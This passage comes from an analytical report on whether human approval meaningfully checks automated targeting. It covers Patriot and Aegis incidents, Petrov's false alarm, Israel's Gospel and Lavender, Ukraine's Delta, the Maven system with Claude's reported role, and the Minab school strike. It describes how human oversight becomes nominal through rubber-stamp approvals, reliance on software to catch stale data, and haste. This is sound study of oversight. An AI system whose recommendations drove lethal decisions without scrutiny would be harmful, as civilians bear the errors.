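The crew had the authority to hold fire but little information that would have given them reason to. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about the other aircraft in the area. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover models from all over the world. It also found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

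After this accident the Army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person took a deliberate step. ARI, again following Hawley, describes how this safeguard failed. When Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, the officer directing the engagement ordered the launchers to ready status. He meant only to prepare them, but the system was set to engage automatically and fired once they were ready. He either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

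An inspector who checked only whether a person had taken the last step before firing would have approved this arrangement. The officer did take that step, but without realising that no further human action was needed to fire. Nobody knew that they were being asked to approve a shot, so nobody had a chance to refuse it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport was also a military airfield, and the flight was 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

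The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues, in their paper on the West Point cadets, present the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which cites a 2018 article in a naval magazine.

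The Navy's own inquiry does not support this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led it, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers.

About three minutes into the flight, a sailor at a separate IFF console picked up a Mode II code, which only military aircraft send. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner had no equipment that could send it. But the sailor had pointed the console at the area around the airport, and it followed a moving aircraft only if he adjusted it by hand. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states that the code came from an aircraft on the ground. The Fogarty report treats this explanation as plausible but unproven.

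The sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew entered it into Aegis as one. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, another officer had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor found no flight listed, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and the route crossed a time zone.

Captain Will Rogers then told his headquarters that he intended to fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided that he warned the aircraft first. His superiors could have refused, but the data link to their command ship was not working, so they knew little beyond what the Vincennes told them. Their approval was close to nominal, although the request came from Rogers and not from software.

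Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing height. His own console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had a similar readout in front of him but passed the report on without checking. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers, who was also running the gun battle, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

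| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Losing height in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision |
| IFF code | Mode III only, throughout the flight | Mode II, from the separate console |
| Position | Inside the civilian air corridor | Leaving its route to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Only what the crew had entered | F-14 |

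Aegis therefore held accurate data that fitted an airliner, but nothing in the investigation shows that it identified the aircraft as one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The report describes one rule for automatically labelling aircraft "assumed enemy", but it applied only to those flying faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was flying at about 380 knots.

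Iranian military aircraft also sometimes sent Mode III codes, so the code was weaker evidence of a civilian flight than it might seem. American forces in the Gulf had a standing order to treat everything that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

The crew didn't look at correct readings, and they trusted a misleading signal from another piece of equipment. They can't have shown algorithm aversion in the usual sense, because the machine gave them no recommendation to reject. Trusting the signal resembles automation bias, though that mistake started with how the sailor had set his console, and most of the misplaced trust was in colleagues.

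The displays made it harder to catch the error. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current height. To find out whether the airliner was climbing, an officer had to check a small readout and notice how the number changed. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* was therefore a little unfair to the crew when it said the ship's screens clearly showed the information. But it was right that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly.

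The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was heading straight for him and ignoring his warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal".

Crowe's argument relies heavily on the unanswered warnings, but an airliner's silence was to be expected and should have counted for less than it did. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency, and commanders told ships arriving in the Gulf that airliners would not reply on it. The other four went out on the civilian emergency frequency, and the investigators found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

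### Similar machines under different rules

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot and Aegis offer similar choices between manual and automatic operation, but the Army and the Navy trained their crews to use them differently.

The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Army training relied on rote drills, and crews knew of Patriot's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the shootdowns on a series of human and machine failures, including an operating philosophy, displays and software that didn't suit the mission.

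The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organisations can build reliance on a machine into their doctrine and training. There is good evidence of this for Patriot. The British inquiry found that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it did so. A force can require human approval and still train people to give it automatically. This crew may have had to confirm the shot, since in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode that left the firing to a person.

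The evidence for Aegis is weaker. The training manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show what the crew had learned and may reflect lessons from the disaster. It also tells sailors to assume that an aircraft is hostile if it doesn't answer the IFF query and time is short, which teaches them to doubt the equipment but not to hold fire.

The comparison also has to allow for different threats. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile has less time than a ship's crew tracking an aircraft, so a more automatic default may be reasonable, as most supporters of an advisory limit accept. But the Tornado and the F/A-18 were aircraft, and a default that suits the fastest threats can be dangerous for slower aircraft.

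Accidents also happened when people did more of the work. On the Vincennes, one sailor misread a signal, another misreported the airliner's altitude, and an experienced officer passed both mistakes to Captain Rogers as facts. Rogers had also reorganised his team, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. Three other crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently.

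Some of the most important defaults came from orders rather than software. The standing order to treat aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies meant that an airliner's pilot had to show that his plane wasn't hostile, and he didn't know this. Crist had the order corrected afterwards.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, rejected a false alarm of a missile attack. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile and then four more, and it gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. If he had confirmed one, they would have had only minutes to decide whether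 to retaliate. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

The Soviet government kept the incident secret and published no inquiry at the time. Most of what is known comes from interviews that Petrov gave in the 1990s and later, and from a retired commander's recollections, so the evidence is much poorer than for the Vincennes. By his own account, Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the system, which he knew was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later said that he had never been sure he was right.

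Petrov compared the alarm with what he expected a real attack to look like. The Patriot crew were less able to do this because, according to the British inquiry, their training had covered generic threats instead of those they were likely to meet in Iraq, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. Training on likely threats and false alarms might have helped them ask how likely Iraq was to fire a single anti-radiation missile at them.

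They would still have had a harder choice than his. If five missiles had been on their way, the radars would have detected them some minutes later, and a wrong call would have left the Soviet leadership less time to respond. If the Tornado had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

One good decision to overrule a machine, like Petrov's, doesn't show that officers should do so more often, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. It would be more useful to know how Petrov would have reacted to a real attack, but he never faced one.

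### Few cases and old software

These are four incidents from several decades, remembered because they ended in deaths or nearly ended in nuclear war. They show how a check can fail, but not how often checks do. In the month before the Vincennes disaster, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. There was no comparable investigation of how those crews read their screens or how many false identifications someone caught in time.

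Warships could endanger airliners even without firing. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton told a British Airways flight to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another airliner.

Studying only mistaken shootdowns would make waiting look safer than it is. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. Commanders then reminded captains in the Gulf that they could fire without waiting to be shot at. Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes had those instructions when his crew shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988.

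The records are also incomplete, even for the Vincennes, the best documented of these cases. The ship's tapes preserved the radar's measurements and many operators' button presses, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two main advisers had done at their consoles, so it is uncertain what the people who made the decision were looking at.

Patriot and Aegis ran on fixed rules, and ARI points out that investigators could trace such a system's behaviour after an accident. They found, for instance, that broad criteria had made a descending Tornado look like a missile. Crews would probably make much the same errors with newer software, since a tired officer can neglect to check a learned model's output as easily as a radar readout. But the software's errors would be harder to explain. If a learned classifier labelled a farm truck as a rocket launcher, investigators might reconstruct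 everything the crew saw and did without finding out why the truck was mislabelled.

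## Target recommendation systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

After the Vincennes disaster, investigators could compare crew members' recollections with data from the ship's computers. The public record on newer systems that recommend targets is much poorer, and comes mostly from unnamed officers, officials defending their own programmes and companies that sell the software.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Who approves | Reported speed | How outsiders know |
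|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Israel) | Little published | Lists of buildings and other structures to attack | Israeli officers, by a disputed procedure | Dozens of targets a day | Unnamed Israeli officers |
| Lavender (Israel) | Data about almost everyone in Gaza | A score for each person's suspected links to an armed group | Israeli officers, reportedly under a general permission | About 20 seconds for some approvals | Six unnamed officers, whose account the military disputes |
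| Delta and related tools (Ukraine) | Battlefield sensor data | A combined picture and recommendations | Little published | Decisions in minutes instead of hours | Ukraine's defence ministry and a researcher's testimony |
| Maven Smart System (United States) | More than 150 data feeds | Detections and prioritised targets | American commanders | More than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours | Named officials, and unnamed ones on the part played by the language model Claude |

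### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used several such programs in Gaza since October 2023, and Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes four of them. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" is meant to alert the army when a target has reached a particular place. The fourth uses mobile phone data to monitor whether people have left northern Gaza, as the army ordered everyone there to do on 13 October 2023.

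Most of what outsiders know about how officers used the first three comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its partner Local Call. The magazine reported in 2023 that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Common Dreams puts the Gospel's output at dozens of buildings and structures in a single day. A modest staff could check that many quite thoroughly, so the volume alone does not show that anyone was careless. It would help to know how many buildings the staff removed from the lists.

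+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (April 2024), claims that the Israeli army relied almost completely on the Lavender program during the first weeks of the war. The program marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and their homes as possible targets. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many supposed characteristics of militants they had. Its data included some civil defence workers. If it treated them as examples of militants, it would have learned to look for people who live and communicate like rescuers.

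Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. They probably meant that one in ten people on its list of 37,000 was not a militant, which would be about 3,700 people. If Lavender had misjudged a tenth of everyone it scored, it would have made some 200,000 mistakes, since Gaza has about two million people. The total would be far lower than that even if every name on the list were wrong and Lavender had also missed every real militant.

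According to the magazine's account, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping permission early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the program had marked someone. An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with a militant's old phone. If most of the people wrongly marked were men, officers who checked nothing else would have approved most of the wrong recommendations.

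One officer, whose testimony Ednews reproduces, spent 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take 17 minutes. He surely had other work, but he could have spent several times as long on each name without filling his day. His testimony therefore fits poorly with the usual explanation for such short reviews, that the machine produced more targets than people could examine. According to Fortune's summary, another reason was that officers thought most people on the list too unimportant to deserve more time. If so, a program that produced fewer targets would not necessarily have led to more careful reviews.

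Other software shaped the strike after the approval. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the army designed "Where's Daddy?" to help it find people when they were at home at night with their families. A copy of his article in the AI Incident Database adds that the army raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill in an attack on one target, sometimes to more than 100 for a single commander, and that automated software miscalculated how many civilians were present. A 10 per cent error rate therefore understates the harm from mistakes, because it covers only the people Lavender wrongly marked. It leaves out the children of a correctly identified fighter and neighbours whom another program failed to count.

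+972 Magazine (2024) identifies its six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, only by initials. Fortune could not verify their claims, and the many outlets that repeated them do not independently confirm them. But the officers had used these systems themselves, and several described conduct that reflects badly on them. People seldom invent that kind of testimony, though they may exaggerate how little choice they had.

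The Israeli military disputes the account, maintaining that its software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of press coverage, adds that the military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviewed targets carefully before strikes. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The claim that the output is advisory is compatible with nearly everything the six officers described, since they made the decisions, and the question is how much they examined first.

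In December 2024 the Washington Post published an account that some researchers read as correcting these first reports. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that the claim about operators having only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". In their reading, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

This explanation puts more responsibility on the commanders and less on the software or the junior officers. Lavender's scores don't make anyone a target until someone sets a threshold. But a commander could set that threshold and also let officers approve each name in 20 seconds, so the new explanation does not by itself refute the old one. Kahn and colleagues make the point tentatively in a short footnote and say the controversy is outside their paper's scope.

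If they are right, the choice of threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as the 20 seconds. Suppose a strict threshold produces 22,000 names, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and commanders then lower it to add 15,000 more, of which 17 per cent are wrong. The full list of 37,000 names has an error rate of about 10 per cent. A commander who hears only that average may find it tolerable without realising that about one in six of the names he has just added is a mistake. These figures are invented, but whenever lower scores are less reliable, the average will understate the error rate among the last names added.

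### Delta and related tools in Ukraine

Ukraine's forces use Delta, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, together with tools such as GisArta and Kropyva, which help direct artillery. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, write that these systems combine data from battlefield sensors, let users search it and offer algorithmic recommendations. For example, a drone crew might report a Russian howitzer, which would then appear on every nearby unit's map, and software might suggest which battery is best placed to fire at it.

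On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on AI in targeting. A Ukrainian researcher testified that AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Witnesses also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helped prepare.

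The time an attack takes can fall from hours to minutes with or without a reduction in human checking. Suppose attacking a howitzer used to take three hours, with staff spending two hours and fifty minutes passing reports between headquarters and ten minutes deciding whether to fire. If software delivers the report instantly, the attack takes ten minutes and the officers still deliberate for all ten. But if staff used to spend one of the three hours comparing the report with other sources, a ten-minute attack means they have given up most of that check or handed it to the software. The testimony supports the claim that Ukraine's forces became faster, but only records of how long each step took could show whether they also check less.

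Speed is also easier to justify in Ukraine than in much of what the six Israeli officers described. Artillery crews usually move after firing, before the other side can fire back, so a Ukrainian officer who takes an hour to decide may lose the target and get shelled again. A howitzer is also recognisably a military object and is more likely to be in a field than in a home. The same tools would deserve less trust if Ukraine used them to pick out individual people in an occupied town.

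Ukraine is fighting for its survival and has good reason not to publish how its officers use these systems, how often the recommendations are wrong or who has to approve an attack. Supporters of AI targeting therefore can't cite a published error rate for Delta, and critics can't cite a well-documented failure comparable to those in Gaza and Iran.

### The Maven Smart System

More is on record about the American system, Maven, because officials like to talk about it. In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated how the software identifies a potential target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him as saying that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. This part of Maven saves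 clerical work without taking anything away from the officer.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in a 2024 report that about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match a cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues cite the report and add that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. The Iraq cell also had about 100 times as many people, so that figure may describe a saving in labour rather than time.

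The finding is impressive, but it compares exercises with a real war, in which some of the 2,000 people were presumably doing work that an exercise does not require. It also concerns only output. If 20 people process as many targets as 2,000 did, each target gets about a hundredth of the human attention. That is harmless if the time saved was all spent copying coordinates between systems, but not if some of it was spent looking at the pictures.

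Maven then became central to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who headed US Central Command until 2025, said that under him the command had built a system for attacking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran (Lyngaas, CNN). Kurilla was proud of the achievement and might have overstated it, but critics of the war give the same figure for its first day.

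Officials have been much less open about the part played by Claude, the language model that Anthropic makes and that Palantir had built into Maven. Anthropic and the Pentagon were quarrelling at the time over limits on its use. The reports rest largely on unnamed sources and describe Claude's work in different terms:

- According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, who cite the Washington Post, Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.
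- Lyngaas writes that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders.
- Futurism, relaying the New York Times, reports that Claude helped to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

A point of interest is something to look at, and an officer who receives one still has to work out whether it is a target. A prioritised target has already been identified as a target and comes with a suggestion about when to strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which is compatible with all three descriptions, but classifying a system by what its output contains requires knowing which one is right.

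It is also unclear what the figure of 1,000 refers to. Some reports say that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and others that American forces hit more than 1,000. These reports do not show that commanders approved practically everything the software proposed, because the two figures could be one number that journalists described in different ways, and many of the sites hit were probably on target lists long before the war. The figure also does not measure what Claude added, because American forces could already attack a thousand targets a day by the time Kurilla left.

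The totals for the whole campaign suggest a slower pace. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Mark Montgomery estimated that there were about a thousand potential targets a day and that American forces struck most of them. If both figures are right, either his estimate describes only the busiest days, or forces struck about a third of the potential targets. In the second case, people or circumstances prevented many strikes, but this wouldn't show that officers doubted the software, since clouds, a shortage of aircraft or a target that has moved can also prevent a strike.

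Kane and Chaudhry also mention a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the program has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, American forces would have completed the 38-day campaign in less than three days, so the figure is probably the number of targets the software can process. A rate of 5,000 a day is one target every 17 seconds, too fast for any one commander to examine them, though a large staff working in parallel might be able to.

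Nobody outside the government seems to know how often Claude's suggestions were wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those figures are a poor guide to Maven, because answering trivia from memory is much harder to get right than summarising intelligence reports the model has been given. But a faithful summary of an outdated report will still give outdated information.

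### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Reported death tolls vary. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* attributes a figure of 175 or more to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the same figure to Iranian state media. According to Lyngaas, state media also reported that at least 168 of the dead were children. Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives a total of more than 165 dead. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

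Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the lowest but best-documented figure, more than 100 schoolchildren. Airwars, a group that researches civilian casualties, spent months recording the victims' names and ages from public sources. The count is a minimum because it leaves out anyone whose name the researchers could not find.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* dates its separation from the base to about 2015, and satellite images show that it was walled off by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Online maps labelled the building as a school, and it had its own website. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was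 not connected to the main database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a military facility.

The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March 2026. According to a New York Times report relayed by The Week, a preliminary finding that month was that Central Command had made a targeting mistake because it used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked the data before the strike. In July, the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final account after more than 120 days. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report from the same month that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In September, officials involved in the investigation told reporters that it had been nearly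 complete for several months.

In October unnamed sources said that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still under way. A draft House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the deadline has no effect while the Pentagon describes the work as unfinished. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not explained the strike.

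Without that report, the most detailed account comes from the officials who spoke in September. They asked not to be named and said they could share only part of what they knew. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times repeat much of their account, but both rely on the same Bloomberg investigation, so neither corroborates what the officials said.

### What is known about AI's part in the strike

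No public evidence shows that Claude picked the school, which is only one of several questions about whether AI caused the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that uses Claude, but neither source rules out that Claude picked the school.

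Accounts differ on how the school came to be on a target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound probably came from a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers review. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* writes that the school was on an AI-generated list, though it calls AI's role unclear. Both accounts can be right. According to the officials in the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the site into Maven with its old military label, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The software may therefore have given new priority to a mistake people had made years earlier. The officials did not explain what moved the site up the list, so it could have been a learned model, a fixed rule or a planner using Maven to sort the entries.

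The officials' evidence is strongest on whether people checked less because they had Maven. They said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on its AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Preparing a list of proposed targets took several minutes, compared with hours of staff work in earlier wars. The officials could not say why people expected Maven to catch old data.

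If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the database entry was sound. The database, rather than the software, gave them a false reason to think that the school was a base. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when their automated aid failed to announce an event. The experiment with the West Point cadets could not test for this kind of error.

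Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in this position, but the position is consistent with that of the officials, who blame the staff for relying on a check that Palantir says was never its job. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that staff who use such tools quite often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. A force can guard against that by telling its officers which checks the software does not perform.

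Officials told the New York Times in March that the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about software. Semafor's sources say much the same. That description is accurate but not very informative, because relying too much on a machine is also a human error. Semafor also reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This point is weaker than it looks, because it seems to describe the normal procedure, while the officials who spoke in September were describing what investigators had found in this case.

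The officials blamed other failures at least as much. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault on the first day, which left less time to finalise the targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site in Minab, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in the planning. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, though the officials were not sure this would have been enough to raise doubts about the target.

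A staff without Maven would have worked from the same database and seen the same false label, so the United States might have bombed the school anyway. On present evidence, the outdated entry seems to have been the main cause, while the haste, the staff cuts and the trust in Maven removed several chances to notice it. Someone with no special skill who spent a few minutes looking at a recent satellite image, or who searched for the building on an online map, would probably have seen that it was a school.

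The commander who approved the strike may have had full authority to refuse it, but needed either that image or the analyst's 2019 note to judge whether to do so. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Their report, which is not binding, also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding on verification does not depend on how much of the work software did, because the law of war requires the attacker to verify the target.

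After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that it may be out of date. This is a sensible fix, and it might well have saved the school in Minab. But officers who assume, as the staff did before the strike, that Maven will catch stale data will now be right more often, and they may be even less likely to check for themselves when it misses something.

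### Speed, volume and the missing refusals

The evidence that these systems made targeting faster and produced more targets is good, because it comes from people with very different interests. Kurilla and Stanley presented the speed of American targeting as an achievement. One of Abraham's sources said that his 20-second approvals saved a lot of time, though he doubted that he added anything. The officials who investigated Minab listed haste as one of the causes of the disaster. If they were all exaggerating, they would have to be doing so in the same direction for different reasons. There is less evidence from Ukraine, but it supports the same conclusion.

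Almost no comparable evidence exists on how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendations. Israel's military could support its claim that people make the key decisions by publishing how many of Lavender's 37,000 names its officers rejected, and why. The Pentagon could do the same for the first day in Iran. Armed forces publish how many targets they struck but almost never how many they considered and rejected. 72news.ru, again relaying The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon described the war mainly through figures such as 13,000 targets hit, and that it stopped supporting congressional visits to the region.

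Some of this is ordinary secrecy, since an enemy could learn from rejected targets what a force looks for. In some cases the records may not exist. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024 in which it had reportedly used AI. The Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI. A force that does not know which strikes began with a machine's recommendation cannot work out how many such recommendations its officers refused.

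The field reports contain little evidence of rejected targets. Israeli officers who checked that a target was male presumably rejected some women, but no published account gives a number. In the American case, a person familiar with Palantir's work told the Los Angeles Times that a review of targets had already caught some anomalies. The new function in Maven carried out that review.

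## How states' rules draw the line

Governments' main rules for military AI deal with weapons, so they hardly cover the software that recommended targets in Gaza and Iran. A government could limit AI to advice through a rule about weapons alone, but that rule would not stop an officer's approval from becoming a formality. It therefore matters whether each text covers advice, action or both, and whether it requires a person to approve each strike.

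| Text | Covers | Must a person approve each strike? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomy in weapons (2023) | Action, and advice only inside a weapon | No | Pentagon policy |
| US joint targeting doctrine (revised April 2026) | Both | A person starts each action now, but AI may do so later | Unpublished guidance |
| US Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) | Both, mainly action | Only for nuclear weapons | Not law by early December 2026 |
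| US, British and French nuclear pledge (2022) | Both | Yes | Political promise |
| US-China nuclear statement (2024) | Action | Yes | Political promise |
| Drafts under the UN weapons convention (2024 and 2025) | Action | No | Negotiating text |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Both | No | Political promise |

### The American directive on weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet that standard if a commander uses judgment in deciding where and when to send it, even if nobody looks at the particular target it hits.

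In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that no single level of judgment is appropriate for every weapon and situation, and that the standard does not require manual control. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the version of the policy then in force neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision kept this approach. Yet in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, and the official did not define "critical".

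The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires approval for kinds of weapon rather than individual strikes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before anyone fields them. They may have to approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets change substantially. This rule is demanding for software that engineers update every few weeks, though much depends on which changes count as substantial.

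The directive does not cover cyber weapons. A supervised gun that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles does not need the senior review, as long as it targets objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when a military need is urgent.

Mary Wareham, who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". Experts in the same article thought the 2023 revision had made approval easier to get by clarifying the process. Wareham is right that the directive doesn't ban any category of weapon. But an approval process can also restrain people if senior officials must sign their names to a weapon that may later kill civilians.

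How the directive treats advice depends on whether the software is part of a weapon. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize them and work out when to fire. Suppose the drone over the orchard carries a missile, and its own software marks the truck, ranks it above two other vehicles and suggests when to fire. If the pilot picks the truck, the drone is semi-autonomous and normally needs no senior review. If the same software runs on a server at headquarters and sends its ranking to an officer, it isn't part of a weapon and the directive probably doesn't apply.

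Even for the drone, the definition leaves out what an officer needs to be able to refuse. Under that definition, a pilot who clicks through fifty marked trucks in ten minutes has "selected" each one.

### The order to rewrite it

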